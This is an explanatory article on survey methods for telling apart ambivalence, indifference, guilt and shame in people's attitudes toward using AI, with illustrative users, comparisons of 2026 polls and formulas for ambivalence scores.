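# Measuring Ambivalence and Guilt in Public Attitudes Toward Using AI

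## What mixed feelings and guilt about using AI are

Many people who use artificial intelligence (AI) tools value them, worry about them and feel uneasy about using them at the same time. Psychologists have separate names for these reactions, and a researcher needs to know which one each question measures. Joan, an imagined user who writes grant applications for a housing charity, shows most of these reactions. She drafts the applications with a chatbot every working day and thinks it saves her an hour. She suspects her own writing is getting worse, and she expects such tools to eliminate the junior jobs where people like her learned the trade. Her colleague Peter believes she writes every word herself, and she has never corrected him.

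### Torn, indifferent or uninformed

An attitude is a tendency to evaluate something, which psychologists call the attitude object, with some degree of favour or disfavour. This definition comes from the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, and Olpak (2026) starts from it in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, a review of questionnaires about AI. Attitudes can show in thoughts, feelings and inclinations to act.

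Joan is ambivalent about using her chatbot because she evaluates it positively and negatively at the same time. *Mixed feelings* (Schneider and Schwarz, 2017) reserves the term for conflicting evaluations of a single attitude object, such as a pecan pie that a person likes for its sweetness and dislikes for its calories. Ambivalence differs from uncertainty, since Joan can be sure that the chatbot saves her an hour and that her prose is getting worse, and still feel torn.

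Joan's brother tried a chatbot twice, thought it was all right and has not thought about it since. He is neutral, meaning he has no strong evaluation in either direction. Their mother has heard of chatbots but has never seen one in use. Chatbots are ambiguous to her, which means she has too little information to judge them. Stapels and Eyssel (2021) draw the same distinctions in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, with a stapler as their neutral object for comparison, and explain why survey writers need them. On a bipolar question, which has one answer scale running from negative to positive, Joan may pick the middle because her two strong evaluations offset each other, while her brother may pick it because he has no strong evaluation.

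A government that mistakes ambivalent people like Joan for indifferent people like her brother may expect little reaction to an AI rule when much of the public cares a great deal and could either support or oppose it. A researcher who makes the same mistake will look for the causes of an indifference that does not exist.

Researchers compute objective ambivalence from a person's separate positive and negative ratings, while subjective ambivalence is the conflict the person reports feeling. *The model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment* (Buttlar, Pauer and van Harreveld, 2025) reviews experiments on when objective ambivalence leads to felt conflict. In one, people with mixed views on abortion or capital punishment reported feeling more torn when both sides came to mind quickly. Another recorded activity in the facial muscles of participants who read that a man named Bob was intelligent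 and dominant. They reacted negatively when they had to say whether Bob would make a good collaborator, where both traits matter, but not when they had to say whether he could write a good research paper. So someone may give a chatbot high positive and high negative ratings and still feel very little conflict on a busy afternoon. A person whose evaluations are all positive or all negative can also feel conflicted, either after learning that other people disagree or from wishing to hold a different attitude.

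### Own use, other people's use and society's adoption

Joan's worries are about different things. She worries that her own use of AI is making her writing worse. Her worry about the loss of junior jobs is about society's adoption of AI, which would continue even if she stopped using it. She also has opinions about other people's use, and thinks less of Peter when his thank-you notes to donors read as if a chatbot wrote them.

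According to the University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar found that people judge a sender harshly once they know that AI wrote the message. When nobody tells them, they assume a human wrote it and think well of the sender. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* describes similar harm to the reputation of people who use AI for personal messages. Neither finding shows how the people making these judgments feel about their own use of AI.

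The ratings in the table are invented for illustration and run from 0 (none) to 6 (very strong). Tom, a second imagined user, enjoys his chatbot without reservation but thinks the spread of AI will harm the country.

| Attitude object | Joan: positive / negative | Tom: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Own use | 6 / 5 (ambivalent) | 6 / 0 (positive) |
| Other people's use | 1 / 5 (negative) | 1 / 1 (neutral) |
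| Society's adoption of AI | 1 / 6 (negative) | 0 / 6 (negative) |

Tom is not ambivalent about anything in the table. Suppose a survey asks him how useful he finds AI in his own work and then how much harm AI will do to society. He answers 6 to both, as Joan would. An analyst who treats the answers as two ratings of "AI" will wrongly classify him as being as ambivalent as she is, because the positive and negative questions ask about different things.

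Some questionnaires are designed to prevent this. *Born to Fear the Machine?*, which studied genetic and environmental influences, used a scale of attitudes to robots that separates personal unease ("Robots scare me") from worries about society ("Robots may make us even lazier"). Olpak examined 51 studies of AI attitude scales published between 2022 and June 2026. Some of the scales cover AI in general, and others cover AI in nursing, defence, engineering or psychotherapy. Two scores labelled "attitude toward AI" may therefore measure attitudes toward different things.

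### Dissonance, guilt, shame and impostor feelings

Tom does have another kind of conflict, because every day he uses a technology whose spread he considers harmful. If he notices this, he may feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that arises when what people have done conflicts with what they believe. The psychologist Leon Festinger introduced the idea in 1957. In one experiment, he and a colleague had people say that a boring task was fun. Afterwards, those who had not been paid much to say so reported liking the task more than those who had. They had changed their belief to fit what they had done. Repetition seems to make dissonance worse. In a 1960 experiment that Buttlar and colleagues describe, people who pledged to eat a disliked vegetable repeatedly over several weeks felt more dissonance than people who pledged to eat it only that day. A daily chatbot habit looks more like the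 longer pledge. Still, Tom has little to reconcile if he thinks that one user makes no difference and so doesn't see his own use as part of the harm.

Guilt is narrower than dissonance. AI guilt is the feeling of having done something wrong by using AI, while AI shame is the feeling of being a lesser person, or of being seen as one, for using it. Most psychologists distinguish the two by what the person condemns, which is the act in guilt ("I did a bad thing") and the self in shame ("I am a bad person").

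Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, think this distinction is drawn in the wrong place. People feel guilty about being selfish or lazy, which are judgements on the self, and they feel ashamed of one particular defect without condemning themselves altogether. A widely used test of the two emotions also has the standard distinction built into its items, so its results are weaker evidence for that distinction. Miceli and Castelfranchi propose instead that guilt concerns responsibility for harm, meaning that the person had the power to do wrong and used it, while shame concerns inadequacy, or falling short of the person one wants to be. On their account, Joan feels guilty if she thinks she has wronged Peter by letting him believe something false, and ashamed if she thinks a proper writer would not need the help.

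Her silence towards Peter proves neither, since she may simply fear that he will tell their manager. Miceli and Castelfranchi distinguish fear of disapproval from shame, which a person feels only if they share the critic's verdict. Someone who rejects the verdict may instead feel resentment, or embarrassment, which is discomfort at exposure and does not require thinking badly of oneself. By this standard, being seen as a lesser person counts as shame only if one agrees. Respondents are unlikely to be so exact. *The Moralizing Effect*, a paper on how guilt and shame affect judgements of blame, notes that lay people do not use the two words consistently.

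Joan might feel guilty about using AI or about concealing that she used it, and these are different acts. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) reports five experiments in which participants imagined sending emotional messages to people close to them. Participants felt guiltier about a message that AI had written than about one they had written themselves. They felt just as guilty when a friend had secretly written the message. They felt no guilt about a greeting card with a printed text, since everybody knows that the sender did not write it. Guilt was also weaker when the message never reached anyone or when the recipient was only an acquaintance. Because the situations were imagined, the answers are partly predictions of guilt. The pattern still suggests that the guilt comes from taking false credit, which people can do with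 or without AI. A person with nothing against chatbots could feel this guilt, so guilt about using AI does not require ambivalence about AI.

Suppose a funder praises Joan's latest application and she thinks, "That wasn't me." This is close to an impostor feeling. *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome* describes high achievers who doubt themselves, fear exposure as frauds and attribute their successes to luck or to help from others. The concept fits AI use awkwardly because in the classic case the person underrates real competence, whereas Joan did have help and may be right to doubt how much of the application was hers. In *Emotional Responses to AI Use*, Cipriani, Menicucci and colleagues (2026) found separate factors for shame, guilt and impostor feelings, which is some evidence that the three are distinct in users' answers.

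Early work used the term "AI guilt" for much of this. Chan (2024), in *Exploring the Factors of “AI Guilt” Among Students*, defined it as guilt or moral discomfort in people who feel that their reliance on AI "might be perceived negatively by others or feel disingenuous". The definition covers fear of judgement as well as guilt, and so do the answers Chan collected from 97 secondary school students in Hong Kong. One student expressed guilt, writing that using AI for English compositions "made me feel like I was cheating". Another feared punishment and was "scared that the teachers will scold me". A third expected that "my skills will not develop", a negative evaluation of one's own use that could be one half of an ambivalent attitude. The answers are good evidence of what students mean by guilt, but they can't reliably show how many feel it, because the questionnaire went to visitors at an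 exhibition on AI in education and asked them to describe a time when they had felt guilty.

### Before the choice and after it

Ambivalence and dissonance both involve discomfort over an inconsistency, but psychologists mostly studied them separately for decades. Buttlar and colleagues combine them in the model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment, which places ambivalence before a decision and dissonance after it. They illustrate it with a diner named Alex who is thinking of ordering a steak. The same sequence applies to Joan when she has to thank a bereaved family for a legacy.

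Before she starts, she thinks that the chatbot would do this in a minute, but also that the family deserves a letter from a person. Because she has to decide, she feels the conflict as uncertainty and anticipated regret. She can ease the discomfort without changing the evaluations that cause it, by putting the letter off or telling herself that the charity's workload leaves her no choice. Buttlar and colleagues call this emotion-focused coping. In problem-focused coping, she works on the evaluations themselves, for instance by persuading herself that the family will care only about what the letter says, and her attitude becomes less mixed.

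Then Joan lets the chatbot write the letter and sends it under her name. She has now made a commitment that conflicts with the negative half of her attitude. This conflict is dissonance, and the model includes guilt at this stage, along with regret, anger, anxiety and shame. Joan can cope in much the same ways as before, except that she can no longer postpone the decision. She is also more likely to change her opinion than to take back the letter, because commitments are harder to change than opinions.

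How she copes affects how torn she feels over the next letter. The conflict will ease if she has really come to think better of AI-written condolences, but it will return if she only soothed herself. If she uses the chatbot for some letters but not others and justifies each choice to herself, the shifts in her attitude may cancel out and leave her ambivalent for a long time.

Ambivalent people are especially prone to dissonance, since whichever option they choose goes against one of their own evaluations. Guilt follows when the evaluation they overrule is a moral one, so one choice can make them feel guiltier than the other. If Joan had written the letter by hand, she might have regretted the lost hour, but she would hardly have felt guilty. Even when the overruled evaluation is moral, other emotions can take the place of guilt. In a study that Buttlar and colleagues cite, people wrote essays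 against their own views. Some reported mainly anger, others fear, others guilt and shame, and some a mixture that included positive feelings. A respondent with a low guilt score may therefore still feel dissonance.

Guilt can also seem to come before people use AI. Vassallo (2026), in *The AI guilt complex*, surveyed 109 academics and found that anticipatory guilt was stronger than guilt after use. One group, 29% of the sample, combined moderate guilt with little use of AI. If these people avoid AI because they expect to feel guilty, that would count against the model of Buttlar and colleagues, in which ambivalence influences what people do before a choice more than the prospect of dissonance does. The evidence is too thin to settle this, because only 3.5% of the academics Vassallo approached replied, and the survey measured anticipatory guilt as worry about one's credibility, which Miceli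 and Castelfranchi would call fear of other people's judgement.

The model combines findings from earlier experiments. In one of the main studies supporting it, ambivalent people became physiologically aroused when they learned they would have to take a side, and stayed aroused after they had done so. Buttlar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how the two conflicts affect each other, and that most participants in this research came from rich Western countries. They also discuss cases that fit the sequence less neatly. A person can commit by default, by letting a deadline pass, and feel dissonance without having decided anything. A standing commitment can also trouble someone long after the choice, as when a vegetarian's presence reminds a meat-eater of a lifetime of meals. A colleague who refuses to use AI might have the same effect on Joan. Daily use makes the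 sequence even harder to observe. Joan decides about the chatbot every morning, after yesterday's letters have gone out, so a survey that reaches her at noon will pick up lingering discomfort about her last choice together with doubts about the next one.

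## Writing survey questions that separate mixed feelings from indifference

The answers Joan can choose from also affect what researchers learn from her, and American pollsters offered very different ones in 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys based on probability samples, in which pollsters choose people at random so that the results can represent the whole population.

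### Five polls and their wordings

Three of the polls had a middle answer. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. They could choose more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. For *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup and Bentley University asked people in May whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,320 adults predicted AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, on a scale from very positive to very negative with "equal" in the middle.

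The other two polls made people take a side. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone survey that asked 1,397 adults whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in their day-to-day lives. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) polled 2,545 adults in October, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the shares who called AI good or bad for society and for them personally.

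| Poll | What people judged | Positive | Middle | Negative | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% | 1% |
| Gallup | AI's effect on society | 9% | 52% | 39% | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US | 18% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac University | AI in one's own day-to-day life | 34% | none | 55% | 11% |
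| ABC News | AI's effect on society | 42% | none | 57% | – |
| ABC News | AI's effect on oneself | 50% | none | 49% | – |

At most 18% of people gave a positive answer in polls that offered a middle answer, compared with at least 34% in polls that did not. The negative share differs much less. The middle answer seems to attract mostly people who would call AI good if they had to choose. The table can't prove this, because the polls also differ in what people judged, the month, and whether people answered online or by telephone. A pollster could settle this cheaply by offering the middle answer to a random half of one sample.

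### What the middle answer hides

Pew's middle answer fits anyone who is equally excited and concerned, whether they feel both strongly or only slightly. Someone who feels neither has no accurate option and may also choose the middle answer, reasoning that both feelings are equal at zero.

Gallup has interpreted the middle answer to its question about AI's impact as both neutrality and mixed feelings. In 2025, 57% chose "equal amounts of harm and good", and Gallup (2025) described Americans as increasingly neutral about AI's impact. A year later, Gallup wrote that many Americans recognise both the benefits and the risks. Each description may be right for some of the people who chose this answer, but the answer does not show how many people fit each one.

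Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America, and only 14% chose the middle answer, "neither good nor bad". In Gallup's survey, 52% chose "equal amounts". The gap suggests that many people who agree that AI is both good and bad would not agree that it is neither, though the comparison is loose because the surveys asked different questions of different populations.

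In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, only 22% of people who had not used AI in the past month chose the middle answer, that they expected an equal impact, compared with 39% of light users and 37% of heavy users. This suggests that the middle answer does not mainly reflect the lack of a view, since non-users would then be expected to choose it most. Annenberg also asked about 13 separate areas, seven of them in an earlier wave in February and March. The "equal" share in these areas ranged from 16% to 28%, lower than for AI's overall impact in either wave. People leaned positive on medical research (57% positive, 16% negative) and heavily negative on privacy (6% positive, 69% negative). Some of the overall "equal" answers therefore probably combine firm opinions that point in opposite directions. People who answer this way are ambivalent about AI as a whole, though perhaps not about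 any particular use of it.

Quinnipiac University asked about excitement and concern in separate questions. It found that 35% of people were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% very or somewhat concerned. Those shares add to 115%, so at least 15% were both. Only 18% were not concerned, so at most 18% lacked both feelings. If the same holds for the people Pew polled, indifference explains at most about half of Pew's 37%.

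Only 6% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very excited, so at most 6% were both very excited and very concerned. But people can view AI favourably without being excited. Joan values the hour her chatbot saves her and might still say that she isn't excited about it, so Quinnipiac's questions wouldn't capture the positive half of her attitude.

### The robots and staplers experiment

Stapels and Eyssel tested whether a bipolar question can make ambivalence look like neutrality. In a pilot study, 39 people rated several words and pictures. The words "robot" and "stapler" both scored almost exactly in the middle of a seven-point scale, so the main experiment used them. In that experiment, 45 people recruited on a German campus, 42 of them students, rated robots and staplers in general from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive).

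They then said how conflicted, indecisive and mixed they felt about each object. Finally, they rated its positive aspects while ignoring the negative ones, and its negative aspects while ignoring the positive ones. Stapels and Eyssel computed objective ambivalence from this last pair of ratings.

| Measure | Robots | Staplers | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar rating | 5.89 | 5.80 | no significant difference |
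| Objective ambivalence | 4.31 | 2.34 | 0.50 |
| Subjective ambivalence | 5.70 | 2.99 | 1.41 |
| Arousal (boring to exciting) | 6.24 | 3.53 | 1.37 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. Stapels and Eyssel call all three effects large, although 0.5 is medium by the usual rule of thumb. They also tested whether the difference between the two bipolar ratings was small enough to disregard (an equivalence test) and could rule out a gap of one point or more. Anyone who saw only those ratings would have concluded that the participants felt the same about robots as about staplers.

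The result for arousal is less convincing than the others. Stapels and Eyssel treat arousal as a consequence of ambivalence, but most people would find a robot more exciting than a stapler even if they had no doubts about the robot. Another weakness is that everyone answered the questions about mixed feelings before the separate ratings, which could have prompted them to look for both good and bad points. This would raise the scores for robots more than for staplers, since there is more to say for and against a robot.

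The sample was small, young and mostly female, and participants judged one word for each object. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a bipolar question can hide ambivalence, but it provides no evidence about how many chatbot users are ambivalent. Bipolar scales also hid ambivalence in an earlier experiment that Stapels and Eyssel followed, in which people rated 29 photographs as neutral even though the photographs differed widely in how much ambivalence they provoked.

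### Asking about each side separately

Split questions ask people to rate the positive and negative sides of something separately. Almost any bipolar question can be split this way. Quinnipiac's question about whether AI does more good or more harm could become "How much good does using AI do you in your day-to-day life?" and "How much harm does using AI do you in your day-to-day life?", each answered from 0 (none) to 6 (a great deal). Joan might answer 6 and 4, and her brother 1 and 0. On the original question, both would have had to say that AI does more good.

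Each scale has to start at zero. If the first question ran from "very harmful" to "very good", it would be a bipolar question again, and a low score could mean either harm or the absence of any benefit. The two scales also need the same number of steps and equally strong labels, because researchers will compare each person's two answers. Both questions must name the same attitude object, or someone who likes AI for himself but not for the country will look ambivalent. Quinnipiac's questions about excitement and concern both referred only to "AI", so some of the people who reported both feelings may have been excited about AI for themselves and concerned about it for the country.

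A question about harm to oneself leaves out any wrong Joan thinks she is doing to Peter. "Bad" is vaguer than "harm", but it covers both.

Stapels and Eyssel told participants to ignore the good side when rating the bad, and vice versa, though they cite later research suggesting that this instruction is not always necessary. It makes the task clear, but it also implies that there are two sides. Someone who has never thought anything bad about their chatbot may come up with something to be helpful. An answer of "not bad at all" lets that person say so, as long as it is as easy to see as the other answers.

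A checklist is a simpler alternative. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. Cautious drew 54%, concerned 47% and skeptical 38%. These add up to more than 100%, so many people must have ticked more than one word. But cautious and concerned are hardly opposites, and a tick does not show how strong a feeling is. An empty box might mean that the person lacks the feeling or that they stopped reading the list.

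### Scales with two scores and scales with one

Academic researchers usually measure attitudes with a scale, a set of statements that people agree or disagree with. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 20 statements and gives separate scores for positive and negative attitudes. The Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory also scores the two separately, with eight statements for each. The ATTARI-12 scale combines 12 statements about thoughts, feelings and behaviour into one score.

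A single score is enough to compare how favourable different groups are to AI. Like a bipolar question, however, it cannot separate ambivalence from indifference, even if the scale covers thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Olpak points out that these are different forms of response and that each can be favourable or unfavourable.

A scale can produce two scores without measuring positive and negative attitudes separately. Olpak contrasts a scale divided into positive and negative attitudes with another whose two parts are "operational and workforce impact" and "clinical benefits". Whatever the number of scores, researchers who want to study ambivalence have to read the statements to see what each score measures.

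Many people with serious doubts about AI would not go as far as the GAAIS statement "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence", while "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" is much easier to agree with. A person's positive score may then exceed their negative score only because the positive statements are milder. In the Inventory, even an enthusiast could agree with the negative statement that something bad might happen if AI developed into living beings. One positive statement is about whether the people and organisations developing AI mean well. Most of the remaining statements are about social issues such as healthcare, inequality, privacy and manipulation. Joan could respond to all sixteen statements without revealing that her own use of AI troubles her.

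### Whether two scores only reflect the wording

Positive and negative statements about AI tend to form two factors, meaning that answers correlate more strongly within each group than across the two. This pattern may not mean that people hold two separate evaluations. All the positive statements are worded in one direction and all the negative ones in the other, so habits in how people respond to wording could also produce two factors.

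The development of the Inventory gives the sceptic some support. Its developers gave 96 statements to 604 American adults in January 2024. They first tried to build a single scale by reversing the scores on the 54 negative statements and removing the worst-fitting statements step by step. The 14 statements that remained were all positive. The developers recognised this as a sign that wording was affecting the answers, and then analysed the positive and negative statements separately. Even within each group, the statistical model fitted only after they bundled together statements with the same opening words, "I believe" in the positive group and "I am" (as in "I am worried") in the negative group.

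The developers still concluded that the two scores measure different things, because the correlation between them was only −0.29. Perfect opposites would correlate at −1. However, people who tend to agree with statements regardless of content get high scores on both sides, and this agreement bias pushes the correlation towards zero.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose people's real positive and negative attitudes each have a variance of 1 and correlate at −0.6. Suppose also that a tendency to agree, which is unrelated to the attitudes and has a variance of 0.25, is added to both scores. The covariance between the scores rises from −0.6 to −0.35, and the variance of each score from 1 to 1.25. The observed correlation is then −0.35 ÷ 1.25, or −0.28. A moderate amount of agreement bias would be enough to turn a fairly strong negative correlation into the weak one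 in the Inventory data.

Another of the Inventory's results fits this explanation. People who reported more depression, anxiety and stress scored slightly higher on both positive and negative attitudes to AI. The developers suggest that distressed people may be more alert to both the benefits and the dangers of AI. The result could also arise because some people choose high numbers on every questionnaire.

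Agreement bias is probably only part of the explanation, though. Stapels and Eyssel describe a questionnaire about humanoid robots in which positive and negative attitudes had a correlation of +0.21 among 1,146 people in Japan and Europe. If the two attitudes were opposites, agreement bias would have to be very strong to make their correlation positive.

A better test would separate what a statement is about from the direction of its wording:

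| | Asserts | Denies |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | "AI tools save me time." | "AI tools save me no time." |
| Harm | "AI tools weaken my skills." | "AI tools do not weaken my skills." |

If the answers group by row, people evaluate benefits and harms separately. If they group by column, the two factors come from the wording. The Inventory cannot be used for this test because its positive statements assert benefits and its negative statements assert harms.

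The number of factors matters less for measuring ambivalence than it may seem, because factors describe how answers vary across a population, whereas ambivalence is a combination of answers in one person. Joan could be torn even in a country where nearly everyone else was simply for or against AI. The objection does show that researchers need a way to tell her from somebody who chooses high numbers for everything. Questions with their own answer labels, such as "not at all bad" to "extremely bad", should help because they give people nothing to agree with. Researchers can also add a split pair about something dull, like Stapels and Eyssel's staplers, since people who rate a stapler both extremely good and extremely bad are probably not reading the questions.

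### Order, "not sure" and the meaning of "AI"

A question can change the answers to the ones after it. If people have just described what worries them about AI, those worries will be fresh in their minds when they rate its benefits. Asking the questions in random order doesn't prevent this, but it stops the effect from always favouring the same side and lets researchers measure it. In the questionnaire for a separate February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) randomised the order of two questions about confidence in government and in companies, and reversed many answer lists for some respondents. In the June question about excitement and concern, Pew swapped the first two answers at random but always listed "equally concerned and excited" last. The effect of that position on the answer's popularity is unknown.

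"Not sure" needs to be a separate answer from the middle option. Joan's mother has no evaluation to report, and a survey without "not sure" leaves her to guess or skip the question. Pew's June question on feelings didn't offer it, and 1% gave no answer. A question about AI and jobs in the same survey did, and 14% chose it. Pew's February questionnaire offers both "equally positive and negative" and "not sure", with a blank line separating "not sure" from the other answers.

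People who choose "not sure" tend to use AI less or know less about it. In the Annenberg survey, they made up 15% of those who had not used AI in the past month and 5% of heavy users. In the Quinnipiac poll, 17% of people who knew hardly anything about AI gave no opinion on its good and harm, compared with 5% of those who said they knew a great deal. An analyst who moves these people into the middle category adds uninformed people to a group that already mixes torn and indifferent ones. Dropping them leaves a sample with too many AI users.

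Even people who give a definite answer may have different things in mind. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI* describes a survey of 500 American adults in October 2025. Half agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. When an AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been thinking of, most said tools like ChatGPT, while others said search algorithms, fitness trackers or something futuristic.

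Whether respondents had considered society made a bigger difference. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven is describing its own method on its blog, and respondents may have come up with reasons afterwards to fit their answers. Still, other surveys show the same gap when they ask about individuals and society separately. The Ipsos poll found that 50% called AI good for them personally and 42% called it good for society. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% said the same about the average American.

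A definition at the start helps a little. Quinnipiac told people that AI "enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", and gave creating text and making decisions as examples. That definition still covers chatbots, medical scanners and weapons. Pew narrowed the subject further by naming products, asking about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". But product names go out of date, so a survey repeated for years will have to change its examples, which could change its results.

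### A short set of questions

The following questions take about two minutes. Questions 2 to 6 use a scale from 0 to 6, with a separate "not sure" option. Questions 2, 3, 5 and 6 run from "not at all good" or "not at all bad" to "extremely good" or "extremely bad". Question 4 runs from "not at all torn" to "extremely torn".

1. In the past month, how often have you used AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot? (Never, once or twice, a few times, many times, almost every day)
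2. Think only about what is good about your own use of these tools. How good is it?
3. Think only about what is bad about your own use of these tools. How bad is it?
4. How torn do you feel about your own use of these tools?
5. Think only about what is good about the spread of AI in this country. How good is it?
6. Think only about what is bad about the spread of AI in this country. How bad is it?
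7. What kinds of AI were you thinking of when you answered the last two questions? (Open answer)

Researchers should randomise the order within each split pair and which pair comes first. Question 4 should follow its pair, because asking about feeling torn could prompt people to look for a conflict. People who answer "never" to question 1 can rate the idea of using the tools instead, but researchers should analyse their answers separately because they are judging something they haven't done.

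To compare the results with Pew's, researchers can ask a random half of the sample Pew's question before all of these. People who answer it after the split pairs have just thought about both sides, so they may find "equally concerned and excited" more attractive than the people Pew polled did. If there is room for only three questions, 2, 3 and 4 are the best choice. Joan would give high ratings on both sides, her brother would give low ones, and their mother would say she is not sure. Joan's answer to question 4 would show whether her conflict bothers her.

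## Calculating an ambivalence score

A researcher can combine each person's positive rating (P) and negative rating (N) from a pair of split questions into one score for objective ambivalence. Psychologists have proposed at least half a dozen formulas. The choice of formula usually matters less than how researchers use the score, because they can easily mistake an effect of one of the two ratings for an effect of ambivalence.

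### Three formulas

Kaplan's formula dates from 1972:

P + N − |P − N|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever rating is higher. The result is always twice the weaker rating.

The Griffin formula, which Thompson, Zanna and Griffin published in 1995, uses the average of the two ratings instead of their sum:

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The ambivalence score equals (3 × weaker rating − stronger rating)/2, so it falls as the stronger rating rises. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* (Hahn, Buttlar and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most common index.

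In *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, Priester and Petty (1996) looked for a way to calculate ambivalence that matched how torn people said they felt. They asked 323 psychology students to rate, from 0 to 10, their positive and negative reactions to topics such as legalised abortion, a brand of hamburger and their own mothers. About half an hour before or after, the students also rated how conflicted they felt about each topic.

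When the weaker reaction was 0 or 1, students felt less torn the stronger their main reaction was. When the weaker reaction was 2 or more, the strength of the main reaction made no detectable difference. Each further step on the weaker side also added less conflict than the step before. Priester and Petty found the same pattern in two experiments with lists of good and bad traits describing fictitious people. Their threshold formula reproduces it, with W for the weaker rating and S for the stronger:

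5(W + 1)^0.4 − (S + 1)^(1/(W + 1))

The power of 0.4 makes the first term level off as W rises. The second term, which lowers the score of people with a strong main reaction, shrinks quickly once W is above zero.

The table applies the three formulas to four invented respondents who rated their own use of AI from 0 to 4. The threshold scores are only a rough guide, because Priester and Petty fitted their formula to longer scales.

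| Respondent | P | N | Kaplan | Griffin | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong views on both sides | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8.1 |
| Positive, with real doubts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Weak views on both sides | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Purely positive | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

### Why the rankings can differ

All three formulas rank these four people in the same order, but their rankings can differ for other groups. Kaplan's formula gives 2 to an enthusiast with one slight doubt (4, 1) and 0 to someone with no evaluation (0, 0). The Griffin formula reverses the order, giving the enthusiast −0.5 and the other person 0.

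Researchers who use Kaplan's formula assume that ambivalence depends only on the weaker of a person's positive and negative feelings, so a slight doubt counts as much for a strong enthusiast as for a lukewarm user. Those who use the Griffin formula assume that a slight doubt troubles a strong enthusiast less.

The threshold formula gives the person with no evaluation a 4, about half the maximum on this scale. That may be reasonable for predicting felt conflict, since Priester and Petty suggest that people who know little about something may suspect there is another side they haven't heard. But it makes torn people harder to distinguish from indifferent ones. Kaplan's formula is the safest of the three for telling them apart, because it gives a zero to everyone whose weaker rating is zero.

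The formulas also treat positive and negative ratings as interchangeable. A chatbot fan with some doubts (4, 2) gets the same score as a critic who concedes some benefits (2, 4). *Valence asymmetries in attitude ambivalence* (Snyder and Tormala, 2017) points out that nearly all models of ambivalence share this assumption.

Priester and Petty show that the choice of formula can determine whether a hypothesis is supported. An earlier study had used Kaplan's formula to test whether people take longer to judge things they are ambivalent about. Suppose one object has ratings of 5 and 2 and another has ratings of 2 and 2. Kaplan's formula gives both objects the same ambivalence score. The Griffin formula gives the second a higher score, while multiplying the two ratings gives the first a higher score. Whichever object people judged more slowly, one of these formulas would have supported the hypothesis.

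Such cases are uncommon, so the scores usually agree closely. In *Ambivalence versus Valence* (Locke and Braun, 2009), the Kaplan, Griffin and threshold scores all correlated with one another at 0.96 or higher.

No formula performs best in every comparison. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, gave 100 German students four words describing an imaginary fellow student and varied how many were negative, from none to all four. All six formulas he compared gave the highest average ambivalence when two words were positive and two were negative. The mix of words explained 21% of the variation in Kaplan's scores, the most for any formula, and 17% of the variation in the Griffin scores. However, the Griffin scores agreed best with how mixed the students said they felt. A researcher can reasonably use either formula, but should choose one before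 seeing the results.

Scores from different answer scales are not comparable. Griffin scores run from −2 to 4 when ratings go from 0 to 4, and from −2 to 7 when ratings go from 1 to 7. Someone who chooses the lowest answer to both questions scores 0 on the first scale and 1 on the second.

### Asking people how torn they feel

Priester and Petty measured subjective ambivalence with three questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The scales ran from no conflict at all to maximum conflict, from no indecision at all to maximum indecision, and from completely one-sided reactions to completely mixed reactions. The subjective score is the average of the three answers. Some researchers use a single question instead. *The path of ambivalence* (2015) uses "To what degree do you experience conflicting thoughts and/or feelings regarding this?"

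The three questions cover feelings, behaviour and thoughts, which don't always go together. Joan has mixed thoughts about her chatbot but opens it every morning without hesitation. If she answered 7 for conflict, 1 for indecision and 9 for mixed reactions, her average of 5.7 would hide her lack of hesitation. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.6 for these questions in Priester and Petty's first experiment. It was 0.9 in their other two experiments and 0.83 in *Ambivalence and Interpersonal Liking*, which asked about unrestricted freedom of speech.

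Objective and subjective scores are only moderately related. The Griffin scores correlated with felt ambivalence at 0.44 in Priester and Petty's first experiment, 0.50 in their other two combined, and 0.62 in Riketta's. A correlation of 0.44 means the two scores share about 19% of their variation. The threshold formula's correlation with felt ambivalence in the first experiment was no better, at 0.42, even though Priester and Petty had built the formula from the same data.

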